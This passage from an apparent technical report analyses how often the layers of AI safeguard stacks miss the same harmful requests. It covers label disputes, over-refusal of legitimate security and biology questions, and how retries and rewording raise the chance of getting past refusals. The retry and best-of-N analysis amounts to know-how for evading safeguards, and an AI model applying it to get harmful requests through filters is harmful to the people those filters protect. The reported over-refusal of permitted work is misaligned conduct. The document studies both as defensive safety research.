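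Two of the Claude judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Their joint miss rate would be 1.1% under independence and 10.5% under worst-case dependence. Both judges missed the same 29 of the 560 actions, or 5.2%. The rule layer alone missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% were missed by both the rule layer and one of these judges, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts.

These figures count a referral to a person as a catch. Yang also used a stricter count, in which a referral is a miss because nothing has actually stopped the action. The results under the stricter count were:

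| Stack | Median φ | Equivalent layers | Lowest possible count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 0.43 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Rule layer and one judge (four pairs) | 0.01 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| All four judges | – | 1.65 | 1.13 |

All four judges together gave fewer equivalent layers than the rule layer plus a single judge. Pairing judges from different companies hardly helped. GPT-5.5 and a Claude model gave 1.34 to 1.44 equivalent layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for two Claude models. A judge from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, tested on two of the three collections of actions, gave 1.26 to 1.34 when paired with the others.

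A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to the stack. When Yang added a set of rules for cloud computing, the rule layer's individual miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the layer caught no more of the requests that a stack of three judges had missed, because the judges already caught almost everything the new rules did.

The difference between the two kinds of pair also persisted when the models changed. Yang collected verdicts from the three Claude judges again, using fixed versions. Individual miss rates changed a lot, with one version of Claude Sonnet missing 95 dangerous actions and an earlier version missing 21. But the misses of two judges still overlapped heavily, and the rule layer's misses still showed almost no correlation with theirs. If this holds more widely, developers may need to remeasure individual miss rates after every update but could keep their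 dependence assumptions for longer.

A φ near zero does not establish independence. Yang had planned a test of whether any remaining correlation was small enough to ignore, but no pairing of the rule layer with a judge passed it after correction for multiple comparisons. Each pairing had only 7 to 14 joint misses under the stricter count, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

The rule layer also did badly on unfamiliar material. It missed about 6% of dangerous actions in the two collections used in developing its rules, but 52.9% in a third, which covered areas such as cloud services and databases. Even if its misses there were independent of a judge's, it would let through about half of what the judge missed.

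GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those referrals count as catches, which makes it the most accurate judge, but 9.8% if they don't, which makes it an ordinary one. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on this choice, and all five favoured GPT-5.5 when referrals counted as catches. Counting referrals as misses is probably better for a chatbot that answers within seconds, since nobody has time to review the request.

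Combining different mechanisms helped less on the risky code snippets from another team, where every layer missed most cases. The misses of the rule layer and a judge were only about midway between complete overlap and independence. The misses of two judges overlapped much more, at 11% to 19% of the way from complete overlap to independence.

Yang measured each action's difficulty by how many of the other layers missed it, and estimated that difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' overlap, depending on which layers the measure included and how it counted referrals. The cause of the rest is unknown. The cause doesn't change the joint miss rate, but it affects how a developer can reduce it. Retraining one judge might remove a shared flaw, whereas a request that gives every judge too little information may need a different kind of safeguard.

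### Seven models and the same 6,000 prompts

Yang's judges read computer commands, whereas Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) studied chatbot prompts in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. Their 6,000 prompts included ordinary questions, openly harmful requests and prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a model's instructions. They gave every prompt to seven models from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. An AI judge, which the researchers checked against two human annotators, decided whether each response complied with a malicious intent.

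Comparing the seven models shows how much the prompts missed by different developers' refusal training overlap, although no service sends a request through all seven as layers of one stack.

| Result | Prompts |
|---|---|
| At least one model failed | 509 |
| Exactly one model failed | 159 |
| Two to six models failed | 332 |
| All seven models failed | 18 |

The seven models' individual failure rates ranged from 1.5% to 6.2%. If their failures were independent, all seven would practically never fail on the same prompt. Under worst-case dependence, all seven would fail on about 90 prompts, which is every prompt the best model failed on. All seven actually failed on 18, which is far from both.

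About half of the prompts were harmless, and mixing them with malicious ones creates some correlation by itself. But this can't explain the 18, because if the safeguards failed independently, we would expect practically none even among the malicious prompts alone.

Some prompts were hard for only one model family. On 43 of them, all three Gemma models failed and no Llama or Qwen model did. Littlewood and Miller's version of the model would predict this if each family has its own difficulties. It is also a reason for concern when a developer builds an input classifier from a smaller model in the same family as the main one, as Anthropic did with Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet.

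### Do models from different developers make different mistakes?

The Gemma result suggests that a developer could reduce overlap by taking each layer from a different company. Studies of language models on other tasks only weakly support this.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

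The 60% can't be converted into a φ, because it leaves out every question that only one model got wrong. Two safeguards that can only allow or block always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Still, the result makes it less likely that better models alone will solve the overlap problem.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how often models err on the same items. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of 1,000 items. The average correlation (φ) between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 items; if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. By Kohli's calculation, the nine models carried about as much information as two independent voters.

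Kohli also tested whether difficulty could explain the overlap, measuring it by disagreement among 100 human annotators. Difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of an independent panel, or 13.5% when the items were divided more finely. This is not a direct test of Eckhardt and Lee's model, because their θ measures how often the programs fail, not how far people disagree. An item can be obvious to people and still mislead every model. A developer who wants to find the hard requests should therefore run several models on its requests rather than rely on what the staff find difficult.

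Oversight is closer to what a safeguard does. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often two models accept the same false claim, using 15 models from five families. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Much of that joint rate comes from each model's own error rate, and a partner chosen for diversity may be less accurate.

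Gorbett and colleagues also tested probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations instead of its answer. Pairs of probes accepted the same false claim 9.1% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the models' answers. The rate was lower because the probes were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers. A safeguard that uses activations may therefore be worth having, but it should not count as independent for that reason alone.

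*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also found that groups of five models chosen for their diversity gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than equally capable groups, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, far more than their average pairwise correlation would suggest. The mismatch remained with only one model from each provider. Anyone with three or more model-based layers should therefore count how often all of them miss the same request, because measuring φ only for each pair could make the stack look much safer than it is.

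Most of this research concerns voting, where shared errors do more damage than they do in a stack. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote discards a correct answer if only a minority of models give it, but a safeguard stack stops a harmful request if any layer catches it. If the questions were harmful requests and correct answers were catches, a stack of all 15 models would miss 1.6% of the requests, and the best model alone would miss 9.5%.

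### What to assume for incidental users

The difficulty model fits incidental users better than any other group, because they do not adapt their requests to the safeguards. For each pair of layers, we then need to know whether the same requests are hard for both, and the best available clue is how differently the two layers work.

The following table uses Yang's results to estimate roughly how large the difference is for two layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests, which is close to the miss rates of Yang's judges. The joint miss rate is 1% if the layers miss requests independently and 10% under worst-case dependence.

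| Pair of layers | Joint miss rate, based on Yang's own actions | Joint miss rate, based on the other team's code snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 4.0% to 6.4% | 6.5% to 7.8% |
| Text rules and a language model | 0.8% to 1.5% | 3.2% to 3.7% |

The last column is less certain because the layers missed far more than 10% of those snippets. Its figures rely on the assumption that a pair would stay equally far from complete overlap at a lower miss rate.

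The developer who expects 50,000 harmful requests a year and can tolerate 1,000 harmful answers needs a joint miss rate of 2% or less. If all the requests came from incidental users, two language models would exceed that limit on both familiar and unfamiliar material. Text rules combined with a language model would exceed it only on unfamiliar material. The developer would approve both stacks if it assumed independence for all users, and reject both if it assumed the worst case.

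In a typical stack, the input classifier and the main model are both language models that read the same request, often from the same developer, so an analyst should treat them as similar. The output classifier is harder to place because, although it is usually a language model too, it also sees the answer, which may name the toxic gas that the person with the bathroom cleaner never mentioned. Four of the classifiers that Mishra and colleagues trained caught 59% to 67% of harmful exchanges from the prompt alone and 72% to 76% when they could also read the response. The response therefore contains useful evidence, but these figures don't measure how often an input classifier and an output classifier miss the same requests. Until a developer has tested that, it is safer to treat them as similar too.

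Even these ranges may be too optimistic for incidental users. Most of the dangerous material in these studies was written to be dangerous, so it usually contains something a safeguard can recognise. A question about mixing two cleaning products may contain nothing alarming, and if its ambiguity misleads one layer, it may well mislead the others.

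## Borderline requests: shared misses and shared false refusals

Some harmful requests get past a safeguard because the evidence of harm is hard to find, such as one line in a very long message. A better classifier could find it. Other requests don't contain the evidence. Someone with a harmless plan and someone who will hurt somebody can send the same words, and reading them more carefully won't tell the two apart.

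Incidental users are hardest for a safeguard stack to handle when their requests are borderline. They don't expect to cause harm, so they ask the same ordinary questions as the many people with harmless reasons.

### One question that three layers can't settle

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to set up his wife's phone so he can see where she is. Many couples agree to share their locations, but he doesn't plan to tell her. He thinks of it as looking after her, which makes him an incidental user, even though secretly tracking an adult is a serious invasion of privacy.

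None of the three layers has information about whether the wife has agreed to be tracked. The input classifier scores the request below the threshold because it is an ordinary question about a phone feature. The main model may recognise that people sometimes misuse location tracking, but without that information it explains where to find the setting. The output classifier also sees the answer, but the steps are the same for every couple.

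If 1,000 men send exactly this question and 30 of them haven't told their wives, a layer that always gives the same verdict on the same text either lets everyone through, with 30 misses, or blocks everyone, with 970 false refusals. A stack of ten such layers has the same two possible outcomes. In general, if a share s of the people who send a text would cause harm, safeguards that use only that text make the wrong decision for at least a share s or 1 − s of the senders, whichever is smaller.

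In reality, people phrase the question in different ways, and the layers react to the phrasing. Suppose each of three layers blocks a random fifth of these requests, independently of the other layers and of whether the wife knows. The stack then lets through 0.8³, or about 51%, of the harmful requests. A developer who tested only harmful requests would find a φ of zero and conclude that every layer helps. But the stack also refuses 49% of the harmless requests, so it turns away about 473 men whose wives have agreed while stopping about 15 whose wives haven't. Independent misses are therefore of little use when the layers block harmless requests as often as harmful ones.

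### People disagree about the labels

Counting misses requires deciding which requests were harmful, and people often disagree about borderline ones. WildGuardMix is a collection of prompts, labelled safe or harmful, that developers use to train and test safety classifiers. For *Paved with True Intents* (June 2026), Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues had six university students relabel part of it.

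To select difficult prompts, the researchers had three small classifiers estimate how likely each prompt was to be harmful, and gave the students only those with an average estimate between 35% and 65%. The students saw each prompt without its original label. After quality checks, 1,275 prompts remained.

The new labels matched the original ones on 72.5% of these prompts. The students judged another 15.2% harmful where the collection had marked them safe, and 12.3% safe where it had marked them harmful. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts, which disguise a request with a story or a role (18.7%), than among the other prompts (7.0%).

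The disagreement across all of WildGuardMix is probably much lower, because the easy prompts never reached the students. The students' labels are also an imperfect standard. Where several students labelled the same prompt, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They marked a request for an insult for someone with a hairy back as completely harmful and a role-play about becoming a master poisoner's apprentice as "uncertain safe", and another group might well reverse both labels.

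AI labellers also disagree with one another. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026), five language models labelled chatbot answers about drugs and weapons, and each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. The paper also examines 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 people. Some raters misunderstood the task and judged the whole conversation instead of the chatbot's answer. Others marked an answer unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject without refusing, or because it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The written policy didn't clearly cover either case. Clearer instructions can fix misunderstandings, and a clearer policy can settle some of the other cases, but people with different values may still disagree about what counts as harm.

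### How the labelling rule changes φ

Suppose two classifiers each miss 100 of 1,000 requests labelled harmful, including 60 that both miss. One reviewer decides that 50 of those 60 were harmless. A stricter reviewer keeps the original harmful labels and adds 50 requests that both classifiers let through and the collection had wrongly marked safe.

| Labels | Harmful requests | Each layer misses | Both layers miss | φ |
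|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 0.56 |
| First reviewer | 950 | 50 | 10 | 0.16 |
| Stricter reviewer | 1,050 | 150 | 110 | 0.69 |

The classifiers gave the same verdicts in all three rows. φ changes so much because, on the disputed requests, the two classifiers agree with each other and disagree with a label. An analyst who calls all of these "correlated errors" may be measuring disagreement about policy.

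Some evidence suggests that published tests overstate misses in this way. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a safety classifier, rechecked 1,420 apparent errors and found many disputed labels, mainly among the apparent misses. It suggests that cautious annotators tend to mark borderline prompts as harmful.

The developer's policy matters just as much. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design questions, grouped in sets of three that described the same kind of task but named different target proteins. In the borderline version, the protein came from an organism that requires a high-containment laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority. Anthropic's models refused these versions 93.1% of the time, and other developers' models refused them 16.5% of the time. Anthropic's models therefore have a false refusal rate of 93.1%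 if the policy allows such research, and the other models have a miss rate of 83.5% if the policy forbids it.

Layers can also share a policy unintentionally, because their developers used the same labels. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, trained a small safety classifier on WildGuard's training data. Another classifier trained on the same data could repeat the same disputed decisions, even if it worked quite differently inside. Some classifiers, such as Qwen3Guard, have a third label, "controversial", for borderline requests. But a live service still has to answer or refuse those requests, and its miss rate will depend on how it handles them.

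Relabelling borderline cases as safe can reduce false refusals, but it can also make a classifier miss more harmful answers. In *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), the developers relabelled 19,033 borderline training answers as safe. The false positive rate halved, but the share of harmful answers caught fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because the classifier treated whole topics as safe. The developers then paired each safe answer with an unsafe answer to the same prompt, similar in vocabulary and length, so that the classifier had to learn the difference between them. A developer who relabelled the training data for two layers without such pairs would risk making both miss the same harmful answers.

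A vote among AI models doesn't settle what the label should be either. In Gorbett and colleagues' true-or-false test, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The researchers could find some of these shared errors without labels by checking whether both models also accepted the opposite claim. The question about the wife's phone has no opposite that would allow a similar check.

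### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Someone who asks how to kill a frozen computer program may be refused because of the word "kill". *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes two test sets for this kind of mistake: XSTest, with 250 handwritten safe prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 prompts that seem toxic but are harmless. The classic sets have become too easy for newer models, and *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found them close to saturated on six models. Newer models can still refuse harmless specialist questions. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 refused the harmless versions of Weidener and colleagues' protein questions 76.6% of the time.

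All these tests measure one model or service at a time. In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the whole seven-safeguard stack described earlier, placed around Vicuna-7B, an older open model. They used 100 harmless prompts that were counterparts to harmful ones and another 400 from OR-Bench.

| False refusals | 100 matched prompts | 400 OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model without safeguards | 8% | 16% |
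| Worst single layer | 39% | 86% |
| At least one layer, tested separately | 60% | 90% |
| Expected if layers refused independently | 81% | 97% |
| Assembled stack | 83% | 99.5% |

The worst layer was an added instruction that pushes the model towards refusing. At least one of the separate layers refused 60% of the matched prompts, about halfway between the rates expected under complete overlap (39%) and independence (81%). Overlap is a benefit when the refusals are false.

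Some of that overlap comes from the test design. The model refused eight of the 100 prompts without any safeguards, and every layer was tested around that same model. If all seven layers' totals include those eight prompts, the independence calculation counts them seven times. Counting them only once gives an expected rate of about 68%, so the safeguards themselves overlapped less than the gap between 60% and 81% suggests.

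The assembled stack lost even this benefit, because it also refused the 23 prompts that no layer had refused alone. Two of the layers change what the model receives. One adds an instruction, and the other scrambles some characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a vote over the copies. If someone asks which garden plants are poisonous to cats, the model might answer with either layer alone. With both, it may see a stern warning followed by a garbled message about poison, and refuse most of the copies. The two layers also alter the internal activations that some of the other layers use.

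Removing the largest safeguard, a separate guard model, hardly reduced refusals. The guard model refused 26% of the matched prompts on its own, but the stack without it still refused 82%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the test with Llama-2, a more cautious model that refused half of the matched prompts even without safeguards. With the full stack, it refused every harmless prompt in both sets. Both models are old and small, so a current service would probably refuse far less. But any developer who combines layers that change the prompt could encounter the same interactions, and testing the layers separately won't reveal them.

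### A threshold that worked on ordinary text

One of the seven layers was a probe on the model's internal activations. Alotaibi and Ahmed set its threshold to block 1% of 805 general instructions. At that threshold, it blocked 26% of the matched harmless prompts and 15% of the OR-Bench prompts.

The likely reason is that few general instructions come near a dangerous topic. Most of them get low scores, so even a quite low threshold can leave 99% of them unflagged. The matched prompts share their topics with harmful ones, so many more of them score above the threshold.

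A second probe, which used an earlier part of the model, seemed to detect topics more than harm. It scored pairs of prompts from two different harmless collections in the expected order 87% of the time, but scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one only 64% of the time. Two safeguard layers that both react to topic will tend to refuse the same harmless requests, and a developer who sets their thresholds on ordinary traffic may never notice.

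A low refusal rate across all traffic can hide a high one among people whose work involves dangerous topics. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them overall and 43.8% of those that involved making a system harder to attack. Defenders need to discuss malware and break-ins in much the same words as attackers.

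### How much borderline misses overlap

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often all the layers of one stack miss the same borderline request. The nearest evidence comes from comparisons of separate models or classifiers.

One of Ferrao and colleagues' classifiers made 61 errors on borderline prompts held back from training. For 66% of these errors, at least one of three other classifiers trained on the same collection gave the right label, so all four shared about 21 errors. This overlap is large, but it isn't a joint miss rate because about a third of the 61 errors were false alarms. These figures also depend on the students' labels being correct.

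Weidener and colleagues found even more overlap between two versions of Claude Opus, 4.5 and 4.6. Each version answered every question five times, and their majority decisions were identical on all 141 questions. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models cited safety policy, and the researchers suspect a common filter rather than case-by-case decisions by each model. If they are right, the two versions are closer to a single layer than to two separate layers that make the same decisions.

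At the other extreme, Anthropic's models tended to answer the prompts that DeepSeek R1 refused, with correlations between −0.23 and −0.33. R1 refused so rarely that these correlations may mean little. Still, developers clearly differ in which requests their models refuse, and a φ from one pair of models can't be used for another pair.

### What could supply the missing fact

Another text classifier would add little, because it would lack the same fact as the others. If it were stricter, it would also refuse more harmless requests. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) provides weak evidence for this. It compared 61 model configurations on harmful prompts and found that they differed mainly along a single dimension, meaning that a model that refused one type of harm usually refused the others too. If borderline requests work the same way,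 a new classifier will mostly raise or lower the threshold for refusal.

A clarifying question can add information. If the chatbot asks whether the wife knows about the tracking, the man in the example will probably say no, because he doesn't think he is doing anything wrong. This works for incidental users because they have little reason to lie, but a casual misuser would soon learn to say yes.

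The safeguards also have to use the answer properly. In Campbell and colleagues' study, models refused 21.8% of the prompts in which students said they were authorised or on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed these statements and kept the tasks the same, the first figure fell to 13.7%. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* also found more refusals when users claimed legal authority. The models may have learned to treat such claims as a common trick. If so, an honest explanation could make a refusal more likely, at least with models like these.

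Account context is harder to fake than a sentence in the prompt. A hospital could confirm that an account belongs to a nurse, and a competition organiser could register the defending teams. Such a check can still fail, for example if someone steals the account, but these failures have little to do with how a request is worded, so the check's misses should overlap less with those of the text classifiers. For the question about location sharing, a notification on the wife's phone would help more than any classifier.

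Human review helps only if the reviewer has more than the text, such as the account's history or a way to write to the user. The students in Ferrao and colleagues' study read the prompts carefully and still agreed only moderately. Review may be feasible if the classifiers flag few requests. The students took a median of 57 seconds per prompt, and at that speed the 500 exchanges that Anthropic's newer system would flag in a million would take about eight hours. But a reviewer who receives only flagged requests will not see the ones that every classifier let through.

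For the safety case, ambiguity acts as a common cause in the beta-factor model. Suppose the developer who expects 50,000 harmful requests a year receives them all from incidental users. Two text classifiers each miss 5,000, including 2,000 ambiguous requests that both let through. If their other misses are independent, about 190 more get past both, for a total of 2,190. A third text classifier of the same quality would stop nearly all of the 190 but none of the 2,000. With only the first two classifiers, the developer would need clarifying questions or account checks that stop about 60% of the ambiguous requests to stay within the limit of 1,000 harmful answers.

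## Casual misusers who rephrase and retry

A casual misuser, such as the student who wants a forged doctor's note, rewords a refused request without knowing which layer stopped it, so the new version is no better targeted than the old one. With enough retries, the student may still find by chance, and keep, a version that gets through a gap all the layers share.

### Ten tries against two layers

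Let q be the joint miss rate for a single try. If every try is fresh, meaning that its outcome doesn't depend on the earlier ones, N tries all fail with probability (1 − q)^N. So:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If two layers each miss 10% of attempts, the chance q that an attempt gets past both is 1% under independence and 10% under worst-case dependence. The chance of success within ten tries also depends on how similar the retries are.

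| Ten tries | Layers miss independently (q = 1%) | Layers' misses coincide fully (q = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every retry gets the same verdict | 1% | 10% |
| Every retry is fresh | 9.6% | 65% |

Overlap between layers helps the misuser, but overlap between tries hurts them, because ten tries that all get the same verdict give no better chance than one. The bounds reverse here, as they do for false refusals, because a single success is enough. The chance of success is at most N × q, or 10% and 100% in this example, and it reaches that maximum if no two tries would ever succeed together.

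The cautious choice is to assume complete overlap between layers and as little overlap as possible between tries. An analyst who also assumed complete overlap between tries, thinking this cautious, would put the risk at 10% when it could be 65% or more.

### Do retries get the same verdict?

A model without classifiers gives most harmful requests the same verdict when they are repeated. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, with the same wording but different random seeds and temperatures (a setting for how much chance goes into an answer). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one verdict (refusal, partial help or full compliance), and the rest received the same verdict all 20 times.

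Most of the unstable requests were ones where the rules are unclear. On one model, 89% of requests for copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the requests about self-harm. Some of the changes were labelling errors by the AI judge. Rewording would probably produce more variation than Larsen found, since these tries differed only by chance.

Reports from live services differ on whether retrying a blocked request works. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a filter at the Chinese developer Moonshot let the same harmless encyclopedia text through twice, then blocked it ten times in a row. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini sometimes refused lawful but sensitive images, and that retrying usually worked. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) found both patterns in tests of harmless creative tasks. Claude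 Fable 5 kept refusing four of them over several attempts, while some other refusals disappeared on a retry. All three reports concern harmless material, so they show how consistent the safeguards are but not how often they miss harmful requests.

Tries within one conversation are even less likely to be independent, because the earlier refusal stays in the model's context. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) found that automated attacks succeeded within five turns in 54.7% of all conversations, but in 6.64% of those that began with a refusal. Part of that gap is presumably because the models were more likely to refuse blatant requests at the start.

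To measure how much rewording helps, a developer has to separate its effect from that of repetition. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that if an attack gets five answers per request, testers should also send the unchanged request five times. Otherwise, they may credit the new wording with successes that came from asking again.

### Requests with different chances

The difficulty model explains both why layers miss the same requests and why retries fail together. In the earlier example, each of two layers missed half of the 100 hard requests and 1% of the 900 easy ones. Suppose 1,000 misusers each want an answer to one of these requests and try up to ten times, with each try independent given the request's difficulty.

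About 94 of the 100 people with hard requests succeed, since q is 25% for those requests, while only about one of the 900 with easy requests does, since q is 0.01%. The overall success rate is 9.5%. An analyst who multiplied the individual miss rates and ignored the variation between requests would expect 3.4%. An analyst who correctly measured the joint miss rate as 2.5% but applied it to every request would expect 22%. Another 90 tries per person would raise the actual success rate only to 10.9%, because almost everyone with a hard request has already succeeded.

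The developer also has to decide whether to count people or requests. If these 1,000 people stop once they succeed, they send about 9,400 requests, and about 1.0% of those get through, compared with 2.5% of first tries. The rate falls because the people whose requests are easy to catch keep trying and add more failures to the logs. A safety case that multiplies the number of logged requests by the success rate per logged request already includes the retries, so also applying the formula for N tries would count them twice.

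Real requests don't fall into two neat groups. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let q vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Its average is a/(a + b), and if a is below 1, many requests have a q very close to zero. The share of requests still blocked after N fresh tries is then:

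share still blocked = Γ(a + b)Γ(b + N) / (Γ(b)Γ(a + b + N)) ≈ [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] × N^(−a)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The approximation holds for large N. The next table shows how much the variation matters. In its third column, a is 0.1 and b is 9.9, which gives an average q of 1%.

| Tries | Success if q is 1% for every request | Success if q varies around 1% | Success if every retry gets the same verdict |
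|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 1% |

When a is 0.1 and the number of tries is already large, making ten times as many reduces the share still blocked by only about a fifth. All three columns start from the same single-try result, so a developer can't tell which column applies from a test with one try per request.

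### Is it really a power law?

A quantity that falls as N^(−a) follows a power law. By late 2024, researchers had found power laws for repeated attempts at mathematical problems and for repeated jailbreak attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this puzzling in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, because if each attempt at a single request succeeds with probability q, the chance of still being blocked after N attempts is (1 − q)^N, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law.

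Schaeffer and colleagues explained that the average across requests behaves differently from any single request, because after many tries the requests with a moderate q have all got through and only those with a tiny q remain. They proved that the average follows a power law if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of q near zero does too. This also explained why the success rate for one model, Llama 3 8B, rose faster than a power law predicts. The model answered all 159 harmful test prompts within the permitted number of tries, and had no long tail of nearly impossible requests.

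If the curve has a known shape, a developer can test a few tries and predict the result of many. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. A simpler method estimates q separately for each request, so a request blocked 100 times out of 100 gets a q of zero and is predicted never to succeed. That method was off by 12.04 percentage points on average, compared with 1.66 for the one based on the Beta distribution. In one case the true rate was 92.6%, and the simpler method predicted 77.2% while the Beta method predicted 89.4%.

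They also found that one automated attack did worse than another on a single try but overtook it by the fifteenth. A developer who ranks threats by their single-try success rates could therefore get the order wrong.

A common shortcut is to plot the results on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, list several problems with it. The points on the line all come from the same data, so their errors aren't independent, and the early part of the curve may have a different slope from the rest. They recommend fitting the Beta distribution to the raw counts of successes and using more of the test budget on requests that haven't yet got through. Their method assumes that each request has a fixed chance of succeeding on each try, so it doesn't cover people who learn from refusals.

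In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (September 2026) disputed the power law itself. A power law has a constant exponent, but when Biroli tested small open models with up to 10,000 random variations of each of 400 harmful prompts, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries, and it showed no sign of levelling off. Biroli argues that the exponent rises because fewer requests have a q extremely close to zero than the Beta distribution implies.

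Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually turns into a faster, exponential fall. Biroli attributes this to the size of the test set, because once nearly every prompt has got through, the curve describes only the hardest one left. A larger set would postpone the change.

The dispute affects what a developer can conclude from a short test. Biroli used data from up to 100 tries to predict the share of requests still blocked after up to 10,000. On two models, Biroli's formula was typically off by a factor of about 1.2 and the Beta method by a factor of 1.7 to 2. A plain power law was off by a factor of up to 20, depending on which AI judge labelled the answers. Because the exponent rises, a power law fitted to a few tries will tend to overestimate how many requests stay blocked, making a safety case look stronger than it is.

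Biroli's absolute success rates are less reliable than the shape of the curve. When people checked a sample of one model's answers, they considered only 14% of those flagged by the main AI judge harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. The exponent rose under both judges.

The dispute over which curve to use matters little for casual misusers. A developer who expects people to give up after ten tries can send every test request ten times and count the successes, without extending any curve. The choice of curve becomes important when someone automates thousands of tries.

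### How strongly ten tries select

A standard measure of the difference between the best of N tries and an ordinary try is:

selection pressure = log N − (N − 1)/N

The logarithm is natural, and the result is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 1.4 for N = 10 and 8.2 for N = 10,000. Raising e to those powers shows, roughly speaking, that the winning try is about 4 times as likely to come from a selection among 10 tries as from a single draw, and about 3,700 times as likely to come from a selection among 10,000.

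These values are upper limits. Many papers had treated the formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only a bound, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses it as one. The formula is nearly exact if no two outcomes have the same score and N² times the probability of the most likely outcome is far below 1, so that the same outcome almost never comes up twice.

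A student who stops at the first version that works doesn't meet these conditions, because the tries differ only in whether they work. If q is 1%, ten tries produce a true selection pressure of only 0.13. The pressure can't exceed log(1/q), which is 4.6 here, however many tries the student makes.

Selecting the best of N tries also can't make any kind of request more than N times as common. Suppose one in 1,000 of the student's wordings has an odd feature that confuses both layers. If the student picks the best of ten tries, at most 1% of the chosen wordings will have that feature, but with 10,000 tries, almost all of them could. Tests with ordinary wordings are therefore a reasonable guide to people who make ten tries but a poor one to people who make 10,000.

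### How often people retry

The value of N for real users is uncertain. The best evidence on retrying comes from *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025), a UK survey from the summer of 2024. Grosse and Ebert analysed answers from 906 adults who used chatbots at least weekly. About 42% of those who answered the question had met a refusal. Of these 351 people, about two thirds had tried to get the refused output anyway, 114 of them once and 117 several times.

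Most of the survey respondents who had tried to get round a refusal were probably not after anything harmful. They gave three reasons about equally often: entertainment, curiosity about the chatbot's limits, and wanting specific information. One was writing a book with a gory scene. The survey asked whether people had ever tried to get round a refusal, so it doesn't show how many versions of a request they sent each time.

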